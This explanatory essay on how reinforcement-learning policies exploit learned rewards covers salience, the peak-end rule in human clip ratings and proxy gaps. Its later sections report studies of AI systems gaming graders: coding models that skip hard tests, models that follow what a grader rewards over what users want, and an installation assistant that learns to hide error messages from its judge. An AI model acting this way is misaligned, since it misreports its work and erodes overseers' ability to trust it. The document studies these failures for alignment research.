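# How policies exploit learned rewards that overweight conspicuous events

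## Learned rewards and what salience means here

A learned reward is a model that scores an AI system's behaviour roughly as a human judge would. Developers use one when they can recognise good work but cannot write a formula for it. They collect human judgments, fit a model to them, and train the system to score well on that model. For example, suppose people judge a kitchen-cleaning robot from a photograph of the finished room. The photograph shows a wiped counter but not spoiled food at the back of the refrigerator. A robot that never opens the refrigerator will get about the same ratings as one that does both jobs, and it will have more time for the counter. If training continues on those ratings, the robot will probably stop cleaning the refrigerator altogether.

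### From comparisons to a reward

The robot's policy is its learned rule for choosing what to do. A language model's policy is the probabilities it gives to possible responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that it collects more reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge the behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled up earlier versions of this idea to deep neural networks, using people's comparisons of short clips from Atari games and simulated robots.

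*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the version now standard for language models. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, because picking the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

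The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three gives about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding 100 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

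Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct but also longer, more careful in tone and more helpful in manner. The label does not record which of these differences led to the preference. In the simplest reward model that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of features, and fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the feature differences between preferred and rejected answers. A feature that preferred answers tend to have more of can gain weight whether or not it was the reason annotators preferred them.

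The fitted score is a proxy reward, the number that training maximizes. The designers want to maximize the true objective, which they cannot observe directly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write these as $\tilde r$ and $r^\star$ and call the difference $r^\star - \tilde r$ the proxy gap. A constant gap does no harm because it doesn't change how behaviours rank. The gap becomes harmful when the proxy ranks behaviours differently from the true objective, because training then moves the policy toward whatever the proxy overrates. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways the designers would not endorse. With enough training, the true objective may fall while the proxy still rises, which researchers call overoptimization.

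Developers usually restrain the process with a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that grows as the policy's behaviour departs from a reference, typically the model before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Liu and colleagues warn that without this penalty, the policy may drift far from the reference and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. But the penalty depends only on how far behaviour has moved, so it is the same for a real improvement and a hack that change behaviour by the same amount.

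### Salience, staging and neglect

Psychologists call a stimulus salient when it draws attention automatically, regardless of what the person is trying to do. *Salience* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2022) describes three things that can make a stimulus salient. It may contrast with its surroundings, like a red jacket among black tuxedos. It may be surprising, like a doorknob that is colder than usual. It may also be prominent, meaning easy to see or recall. On a sunny day, for example, the pleasure of driving a convertible is so prominent that buyers forget about driving it in the snow.

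Their model of choice applies quite directly to rewards. An option has attributes $a_k$, each with a proper weight $\pi_k$, and its value is the sum $\sum_k \pi_k a_k$. Salience distorts these weights, so that a salient attribute gets more than $\pi_k$ and a nonsalient one gets less.

A judge can give credit for every task and still weight the tasks wrongly. Suppose each minute a robot spends on the refrigerator is really worth 2 points and each minute on the counter 1 point, but a judge who finds shiny counters striking reverses these values. Ten minutes on the counter then score 20 points but are worth 10, while ten minutes on the refrigerator score 10 and are worth 20. If the robot has ten minutes and maximizes its score, it will spend them all on the counter, even though the judge gives some credit for the refrigerator.

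For a learned reward, salience is how readily a judge or reward model detects a feature or event, regardless of how much it matters to the task. Salient features and events often do matter. For example, a robot smashing a glass is both easy to notice and bad, so a judge is right to mark it down.

Staging means producing a conspicuous sign of success without the success it normally indicates, as when the robot pushes a cloth along a counter that stays sticky. Neglect means that performance falls or stops improving on a part of the task that matters but barely affects the reward. Either can occur without the other. For example, a robot may clean the counter well but neglect the refrigerator.

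Occasional random errors by raters largely cancel out with enough labels. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This doesn't correct errors that consistently lean the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a proposal for auditing preference labels, points to research on annotator disagreement that found variation in labels often has structure. A preference for conspicuous events would be structured in this sense, and more labels from the same raters would only help the reward model reproduce it.

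A robot that cannot do a task can also appear to neglect it. If its gripper cannot open the refrigerator, the food will stay inside under any reward, whereas neglect should decrease when the reward improves.

### How salience gets into a reward

In the kitchen photograph example, the judge sees only part of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its model, the judge sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and compares behaviours by their expected value under that belief. If developers run standard RLHF as though the judge had seen everything, the optimal policy is the one whose behaviour looks best to the judge. This result assumes that the same events always produce the same observations and that comparisons are unlimited. Paying closer attention would not help this judge much, because the judge never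 receives the missing information.

Other judges see everything and still weigh some moments more than others. The reward model of Christiano and colleagues adds up reward evenly over a clip. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) notes that this assumes a person assesses each step independently and then adds up the steps accurately, with equal weights. But according to psychology's peak-end rule, people tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end, so someone watching a clip may overweight both. The 2021 study's experimenters therefore looped their videos endlessly and set no time limit, hoping to partly reduce the effect. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) instead builds the rule into a reward model. One of its two hypotheses is that when people step in to correct a robot,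 the perceived value of its behaviour peaked some time earlier and then dropped until they intervened. Both papers assume the rule, so they give a reason to expect the bias in raters but do not measure it.

A reward can also leave something out entirely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and limited resources cap the sum of their squares at 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the reward. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Maximizing the two rewarded attributes gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

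Their general theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If an unlisted attribute were above its minimum, the system could trade a little of it for more of a listed one, so optimization would not yet have settled. This depends on the attributes drawing on the same resources, as the counter and refrigerator both take up the robot's time.

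How bad the minimum is depends on the case. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth points out that people can still end up better off than they started if the minimum is not very low and the gains elsewhere are large. Neth proposes that they eventually end up worse off if some unlisted feature is now above its minimum and any state where it reaches that minimum is worse than the present one. A university department that maximizes its publication count meets this condition if its papers currently have some significance and no number of worthless papers would make up for losing it.

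Neth also separates proxies that omit features from proxies that include every feature but weigh them wrongly. Uneven attention produces the second kind. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) find conditions under which a proxy that responds to every attribute can still be catastrophic, meaning that it drives true value to its lowest level as optimization grows without limit. Actual training runs stop well short of that limit.

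The reward model can add a distortion of its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers in which one surface feature was exaggerated, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases, while the other meaningful features stayed the same. The models went against the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The paper also found that these features were unevenly spread between the chosen and rejected answers in human preference data, an imbalance that a regression on differences would pick up.

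### What would count as evidence

Three observations together make a case that a policy is exploiting an overweighted event. First, performance on the conspicuous part of the task rises during training. Second, performance on a less noticeable but important part falls, or stalls while the rest improves. Third, training with a control reward that lacks the suspected bias does not produce the same pattern.

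Improvement in the conspicuous part of a task may, on its own, be ordinary progress. Even if another part gets worse at the same time, the cause could be a trade-off that any training on the task would run into, and the control checks for that. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, give a good template. They trained robot policies against learned visual rewards and, separately, against a simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task. They kept the starting policy, training algorithm and budget the same, so they could attribute the difference in outcomes to the reward.

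It is still unclear what was wrong with the reward. A learned reward may be biased toward striking events, but it also differs from a completion record in accuracy, timing and how much credit it gives for partial progress. A stricter experiment would change only how noticeable an event is. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* comes close to this by altering answers and testing how preference models judge them. A full test would apply the same manipulation while training a policy.

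### Selection without intent

A policy can learn staging without representing a judge, though the word suggests a performer with an audience in mind. Training samples many attempts, scores them, and makes the kind that scored well more likely. In some early attempts, the kitchen robot happens to spend longer on the counter. Those attempts score higher, so training strengthens whatever led to them, and after thousands of rounds the robot wipes counters and ignores refrigerators. Lang and colleagues define misleading behaviour by how far it inflates the judge's estimate, and contrast this with work that makes intention part of the definition of deception.

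*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a project of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. Either can occur without the other. A coding model can acquire the narrow habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped without ever reasoning about reward, and a reward-seeker may behave well without hacking anything.

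Some language models do seem to seek reward, though. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or the developer, wanted the opposite; the other set reversed the two. The researchers measured how much more the copies' code followed the grader than the other authority. Over one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, this gap tended to widen, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. In the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the gap on one coding feature averaged 33 points, and it was 86 points in a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. A capable model that stages success may therefore be acting from habit or from a belief about its grader, and the behaviour can look the same. The difference matters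 for repairs because, as Højmark and colleagues warn, training against misbehaviour may change only what a reward-seeker believes the grader rewards.

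## Human comparisons of behaviour clips

If people judge clips by the peak-end rule, a reward model that sums rewards over every step will give striking moments too much credit when developers fit it to those people's choices. The psychological evidence for the rule is strong, but the link to trained policies is still an inference.

### The peak-end rule

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students plotless film clips, such as an amputation or penguins diving off a glacier. Each clip had a short version and one about three times as long. The students moved a knob to report their feelings from second to second, then rated each clip overall. The researchers added the most extreme feeling in each record to the average over its last ten seconds. This sum correlated with the overall ratings at 0.78 for pleasant clips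 and 0.69 for unpleasant ones, a pattern known as the peak-end rule.

The length of the clip mattered much less, an effect psychologists call duration neglect. Length correlated with the ratings at 0.13 and 0.25, and these correlations fell to 0.06 and −0.02 once the researchers controlled for the peak and the end. Fredrickson and Kahneman urge caution about the last two figures and put more weight on the overall pattern. For example, a 100-second film of a puppy got slightly lower ratings than its 33-second version, although viewers' feelings stayed positive almost to the end.

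Duration neglect can even lead people to choose more pain. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by about one degree, which still hurt. When the students chose a trial to repeat, 22 picked the longer one. Most could tell that it had lasted longer, but they didn't use that information when choosing.

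Someone comparing robot clips is judging another agent's behaviour, and the peak-end rule seems to hold for such judgments too. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people read discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. The peak and final ratings explained 94% of the variation in people's judgments, and duration explained only 3% more. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less bad than 2, 5, 8, although it contains the same discomfort plus five more minutes.

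*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), found a large and robust peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration. However, *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research in three national samples on how people rate whole days. The time-weighted average of people's feelings best predicted their ratings, and they largely ignored how the day ended. The peak-end effect may therefore be weaker for most robot clips, which are probably closer to an ordinary day than to an amputation film.

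The way people give their judgments also matters. In *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2000) argue that people should attend more to duration when they choose between experiences or compare them directly, and clip labelling involves both. They also point out that choosing the longer painful trial doesn't prove duration neglect. Suppose someone adds up the discomfort ratings for every minute and then adds the final change. They would score the series 2, 5, 8 at 18 (15 + 3) and the series 2, 5, 8, 4 at 15 (19 − 4), so they would prefer the longer series even though they counted every minute.

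The nearest evidence about training data comes from emotion labelling. *PREFAB* (2026) cites earlier work in which peak-end bias strongly influenced the labels people gave after an experience. Its own method makes use of this bias by having people label only the key moments.

### From clip labels to a reward

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue connect the effect to video in particular. A line plot shows a whole path at once, but a video unfolds over time, so its later parts are easier to remember. They played the two videos side by side so that neither came first. They also looped the videos, which helps a judge who has forgotten the middle of a clip but may do less for one who remembers the middle and doesn't count it, like the students in the cold-water experiment.

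A judge who scores each clip by averaging its peak and its end could distort a reward. Suppose that in clip A, a robot wipes a counter steadily. In clip B, it dawdles for eight steps and then clears a large spill in two. In clip C, it dawdles throughout.

| Clip | True value of each step | True total | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 at all ten steps | 50 | 5 |
| B | 1 at eight steps, then 9 and 8 | 25 | 8.5 |
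| C | 1 at all ten steps | 10 | 1 |

The judge prefers B to A, although A is worth twice as much. A reward that adds up the values of individual steps can match this preference only if some of those values are wrong. If every other value stays correct, the two striking steps must earn more than 42 points in total instead of the correct 17, or each steady step must earn less than 2.5 instead of 5. The reward could also overrate dawdling, which would reduce steady work's advantage over it.

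Comparisons with clip C show how large the distortion is. Suppose the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, using the scores in the table. A leads C by 4 points over ten steps, so the fitted reward makes a steady step worth 0.4 more than a dawdling one. B leads C by 7.5 points, all from two steps, so a striking step is worth 3.75 more on average. The true leads per step are 4 for a steady step and 7.5 for a striking one. The striking step's lead should therefore be about twice as large, but the fitted reward makes it more than nine times as large.

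A policy trained on this reward will look for more spills to clear, and may learn to make them. Whether this does harm depends on how long each striking step takes to set up. If the robot could clear a spill at every step, it would do more good than by wiping steadily. But if every striking step takes at least one dawdling step to set up, steady wiping is better, although the striking routine still gets a higher fitted reward until the setup takes nine steps. The judge would not have rated a clip higher for all this repetition, because a clip with five dramatic moments has about the same peak as a clip with one, whereas the reward model adds reward for each moment.

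Overweighting a clip's most intense moment is probably more harmful than overweighting its end. If developers cut clips at random points, any kind of step can come last, so a bias toward endings adds mostly noise. Intense events tend to be the same kinds of event in every clip, so a bias toward them keeps rewarding the same behaviour.

Fitting can also produce extreme rewards when the judge is unbiased. When Bewley and Lecue estimated step rewards by least squares, states that appeared only in especially good or bad clips got extreme values, even if a clip spent just one step there. Many other states got values near zero. They switched to a method that spreads each clip's credit evenly over its steps.

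Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that comparisons constrain only the order of clips, not the reward for each step. They therefore penalize large rewards and sudden changes between steps. If the only label were the preference for B over A, this penalty would spread B's reward advantage evenly over its ten steps. Dawdling would then earn as much reward as clearing the spill, so the penalty would flatten the spike without recovering the true values.

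### Whether people add up rewards at all

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compared an alternative with the assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and stops just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

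Their alternative is regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V^*(s)$ is the most reward an agent could still collect from state $s$. A clip of perfect decisions has zero regret. The car heading for the wall has high regret because its end state is so bad.

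The experiment used a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small penalties for driving and small rewards for coins. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts and practised driving before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did. Its average prediction loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

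The researchers then learned rewards from subsets of these preferences and computed the best policy for each reward. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences per subset, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the summed model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies. The researchers had collected part of the data solely to improve the summed model's results, and without that part it did worse than a policy that moves at random.

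This is good evidence that people do more than add up rewards, but it doesn't test the peak-end rule, because the experiment didn't vary how intense the moments were. It also suggests that giving the end of a clip extra weight can be sensible, because the end shows where the agent is heading. Similarly, Bewley and Lecue warn that judges may respond to what they expect to happen next or to what nearly happened. A test for end bias would therefore need clips whose final states are equally promising.

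### Weighting important moments on purpose

Some researchers deliberately give certain moments extra weight. A comparison shows which clip is better but not which steps made it better, and with few labels, many different rewards fit equally well. *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) narrows the choice with a second model that learns to predict what happens next in the environment. This model's attention weights indicate which earlier steps it uses most for a prediction. An extra term in the reward model's training then pulls each step's reward toward that step's share of the attention weights.

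In simulated robot-arm tasks, the method's average normalized success rate was 0.66, against 0.53 to 0.56 for four earlier methods. In simulated locomotion tasks, its normalized return was 0.59, against 0.48 to 0.55. On a window-opening task, it did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE, the method it builds on, did with perfect labels. The attention weights contributed to the gain, since spreading credit evenly did about as well as PEBBLE on that task. But the policy learned nothing when the extra term dominated training.

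In these experiments, a program compared clips by summing a hand-written reward over each one, and the wrong labels were random flips. The results show that attention weights can help recover a summed reward from few labels, but the experiments didn't test a judge who overweights peaks. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that the states people find important may differ from those their model weights heavily.

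Kim and colleagues introduced the Preference Transformer in 2023. According to Verma and Metcalf, it instead assumes that a preference reflects a weighted sum of rewards, and it learns a reward and a weight for each step. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* also estimates which moments mattered. Under its peak-and-drop hypothesis, training alternates between locating the most likely peak before each human intervention and refitting the values around it.

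Giving some steps extra weight helps when those steps decide the outcome. For example, if a robot's position before a jump determines whether it lands safely, the steps in which it lines up should get most of the credit. The extra weight is misleading when a moment attracts attention for some other reason, such as a loud noise or a sweeping gesture.

Developers can use the weights to explain the judge's choices and then leave them out of the policy's reward. In the counter example, a model built on the peak-end rule could assign 9 and 8 to B's last steps and 5 to A's, and the unweighted sum would then rank A first. If developers multiplied the weights into the policy's reward, the mistake would return.

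Even the better approach cannot recover information that the labels lack. The choice of B over A depends only on B's last two steps, so the model has to learn the value of dawdling from other clips, such as C. Learning such values is even harder when judges cannot see part of the work or when visual reward models miss brief events.

### Peak bias in value learning

A policy's training can favour peaks even when the reward is accurate. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of a state, which is the total reward an agent can expect from there on. With an eligibility trace, a surprising reward also changes the estimates for earlier states. A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the change reaches.

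In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to estimate the value of two ten-step paths. One path gave 2 points at every step. The other gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing otherwise. With a 5% discount for each step of delay, the steady path is worth 16.05 and the peaked path 12.81. But when λ was between about 0.15 and 0.50, the network estimated a higher value for the peaked path.

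The reversal appeared under stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size, where a larger error causes a proportionally larger change to the network. Both paths share the same network, so one big reward can outweigh many small ones. The reversal disappeared under RMSprop, an optimizer that scales down updates when recent gradients have been large. Veselý and colleagues conclude that adaptive optimizers like this are theoretically necessary for accurate values. One toy task and two optimizers are thin evidence for that claim, and the network only estimated values without choosing a path. Still, the result gives another reason to use a control reward. If a policy also chases striking events under an accurate reward, the cause may be the optimizer rather than the raters.

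Searches have found no study that measures peak-end bias in real RLHF labels and traces its effect on a trained policy. An experiment using a variant of the delivery game could do both, because the experimenters set the true rewards. They could show people pairs of clips with equal total reward and equally good final positions, where one clip has several small coins and the other has a single large coin. A consistent preference for the clip with the large coin would reveal the bias. The experimenters could then fit a reward to those choices, train a policy on it, and check whether the van passes up more valuable routes to collect large coins.

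## An assistant that hides its error messages

A judge who gives striking moments too much credit still sees the whole clip. When a judge sees only part of the work, a policy can raise its score by changing what the judge sees, as when a simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp an object. Lang and colleagues study this problem with a small example in which an AI assistant installs software, a person judges its work from a log, and developers train it with RLHF. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log, and it learns to do so unless the judge is very suspicious.

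### What the log leaves out

The assistant has to install drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. Installing CUDA earns another 10, but a failed attempt loses 5. Once the drivers are in place, the assistant can stop, run the ordinary CUDA installation command, or run a version that discards error messages. Discarding the messages doesn't affect whether the installation works. A hidden failure loses $r$ more points than a visible one, because people would rather know about the failure.

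A successful installation appears in the log either way, but a failure appears only if the assistant used the ordinary command. A log that mentions the drivers but not CUDA therefore has two possible explanations. Either the assistant stopped, or it tried, failed and discarded the error. Write $p_H$ for the probability that the judge gives to a hidden failure. In one of the experiments, $r$ was 1 and $p_H$ was 0.5, which gives these returns (total rewards):

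| After installing the drivers | CUDA entry in the log | True return | Return the judge expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs, with either command | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, ordinary command | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, errors discarded | None | −5 | −2 |
| The assistant stops | None | 1 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of −5 and 1, because this judge knows that a silent log may hide a failure and marks it down accordingly.

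### Why training rewards the appearance

In the general model, a sequence of states $s$ produces observations $O(s)$. The judge has a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about which sequence $s'$ lies behind them. If $G$ is the true return, the observation return of $s$ is the return that the judge expects:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

The judge chooses between two logs according to the Bradley-Terry model, using their observation returns as scores. A log without a CUDA entry scores 2 points higher than a log with an error, so the judge prefers it about 88% of the time. A judge who knew that the first log omitted a failure would score it −5 and the log with the visible error −4, and would prefer the visible error about 73% of the time.

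Standard RLHF treats these choices as evidence about true returns because it assumes that the judge saw everything. Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in scores, so with unlimited comparisons the reward model predicts the judge perfectly and recovers the observation return of every sequence, up to an irrelevant constant. It cannot recover the true return, because stopping and failing silently produce the same log and therefore the same choices. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy with the highest average observation return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, which is not the policy the designers wanted, the one with the highest average true return, $J$.

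If half of all CUDA attempts succeed, the assistant's three options compare as follows:

| Policy after installing the drivers | Average true return $J$ | Average observation return $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary command | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Command that discards errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stop | 1 | −2 |

Discarding errors scores higher because a failure then gets −2 instead of −4. The assistant loses half a point of true value but gains one point of apparent value. The ordinary command would score higher only if the judge thought the probability of a hidden failure was above $5/(5+r)$, about 83% here, which is the level at which a silent log looks as bad as a visible failure.

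### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the judge's mistakes with an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\ G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big).$$

Averaging these over a policy's behaviour gives $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its $\bar E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher. The assistant that discards errors shows deceptive inflation relative to one that uses the ordinary command. Half of its attempts fail, and the judge overestimates each failure by 3 points, so its $\bar E^+$ is 1.5, compared with 0 for the other assistant.

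A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower true return $J$. Typically, it sacrifices some true return to make a good impression. For example, a PhD student might spend an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail. The adviser is better informed, but there is no time left to discuss what to do next.

A suspicious judge can cause overjustification in the CUDA example. Suppose an attempt succeeds only 10% of the time, and the judge is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, for 1 point. But the judge would value the resulting silent log at −4.4, below the ordinary command's average of −2.5. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to run the command, even though it will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

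Another of the paper's examples produces neglect. The assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical computing. The ordinary NumPy command logs errors but not successes. A verbose option logs both but loses 1 point because people dislike the clutter. A successful NumPy installation earns 5 points, a failed attempt loses 1, and half of all attempts succeed. Using the ordinary command is the best policy, and it earns an average of 2 points more than stopping after Python.

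If the log doesn't mention NumPy and the judge is 90% sure that the assistant installed it quietly, the judge gives the log 4.5 points of credit for NumPy. The assistant then learns to skip installing NumPy, because it gets this credit without risking a visible error. If the judge is only 10% sure, the assistant learns to use the verbose option, which loses half a point of true value but shows that the assistant did the work.

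Skipping NumPy is clearly deceptive inflation. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because the judge can't underestimate work that the assistant didn't do, so $\bar E^-$ falls along with the true return. The name fits badly, since the assistant justifies nothing. A low $\bar E^-$ may therefore mean that a policy has shown its work or that it has stopped doing work the judge might overlook.

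### At least one failure must occur

Suppose a policy $\pi^*$ is truly optimal but does not maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$, while $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ but is not truly optimal. Lang and colleagues prove that, relative to $\pi^*$, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof rests on an identity that follows from the definitions:

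$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

Moving from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side increases. The right side must increase too, so $\bar E^+$ rises or $\bar E^-$ falls. A rise in $\bar E^+$ together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation. A fall in $\bar E^-$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification.

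The theorem holds whatever the judge believes, however unreasonable. It also covers direct preference optimization, a method that trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. But the theorem requires deterministic observations. If a log dropped lines at random, for example, the fitted reward might not equal the observation return. The theorem also assumes that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model on expected returns. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't, but they consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

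Observations in the model depend only on the state of the environment, so the model doesn't cover an assistant that describes its own work to the judge, as assistants now commonly do.

The theorem also doesn't establish how large the failure is. Discarding errors reduces true value by $(1-p)r$ points when the chance of success is $p$, so people lose very little if they barely mind hidden failures.

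Deceptive inflation depends on the judge's beliefs lagging behind the assistant's behaviour. If the judge knew exactly which policy the assistant was following and reasoned perfectly about it, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. Judges who occasionally discovered a hidden failure would probably become more suspicious of silent logs. Above 83% suspicion, discarding errors would no longer benefit the assistant, but the same suspicion leads to overjustification when CUDA is unlikely to install.

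### Modelling what the judge can see

The obvious repair is to tell the learning algorithm what the judge saw and believed, so it can look for true returns that would explain the judge's choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated judge. They gave the algorithm the judge's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of sequences, fitted a reward to each state, and computed the best policy for that reward. In each case, all ten training runs produced the same policy.

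| Task | Chance of success | Judge's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF that models the judge's view | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Discard errors | Discard errors | Ordinary command |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Ordinary command | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Skip NumPy | Ordinary command | Ordinary command |
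| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Verbose option | Ordinary command | Ordinary command |

Separate runs of standard RLHF varied the judge's beliefs and the penalties for hiding errors or cluttering the log. The CUDA assistant switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted, and the NumPy assistant did so in all but four settings. These runs did not use human judges, so they check only the mathematics.

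The new method failed in the first CUDA case because the judge's choices did not contain enough information to determine the reward. The log is the same whether the assistant succeeds with the ordinary command or with one that discards errors. If the judge considers these two cases equally likely, adding 100 points to success with errors discarded and subtracting 100 from ordinary success leaves their average unchanged, so the judge makes the same choices. But a policy trained on the altered reward would discard errors.

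Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. A change to the return belongs to this set if some reward on individual states could produce it and if, for every possible log, it averages to zero under the judge's beliefs. No amount of data removes the ambiguity. The other CUDA case had ambiguity too, and they attribute its good result to luck. In another of their examples, some of the rewards that fit the judge's choices lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

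The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though the score for a silent log mixes the value of stopping after Python with the value of a quiet success. The algorithm can work out the value of stopping from other logs, which involve the same states and each have only one explanation, and then solve for the value of a quiet success. If silence scores 4.5 points more than stopping, and the judge is 90% sure that silence means success, a quiet success must be worth 5 points more than stopping.

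When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return. But someone still has to specify those beliefs, which differ between people, and in a complex environment nobody has a belief about every detail of the state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them.

In the CUDA example, the developers could change the environment. If they blocked the option to discard errors and the judge knew this, each log would have only one explanation, and standard RLHF would find the best policy. In the NumPy example, a one-line confirmation that nobody minded reading would have the same effect.

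### Why hidden work gets less effort

The assistant skipped NumPy because the judge gave it credit for work it hadn't done. Economists studying pay found that an agent with limited effort can also neglect part of a job when the judge gives that part too little credit, even if the judge isn't mistaken about what was done.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job is finished on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. For a fixed wage, the contractor will willingly work up to a certain number of hours and divide them however the homeowner likes. But if the homeowner offers any bonus for finishing on time, an hour of hurrying pays more than an hour of care, so the contractor spends no time on care. If a careless job is worthless, the homeowner should pay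 a fixed wage, even though finishing on time is valuable and easy to measure.

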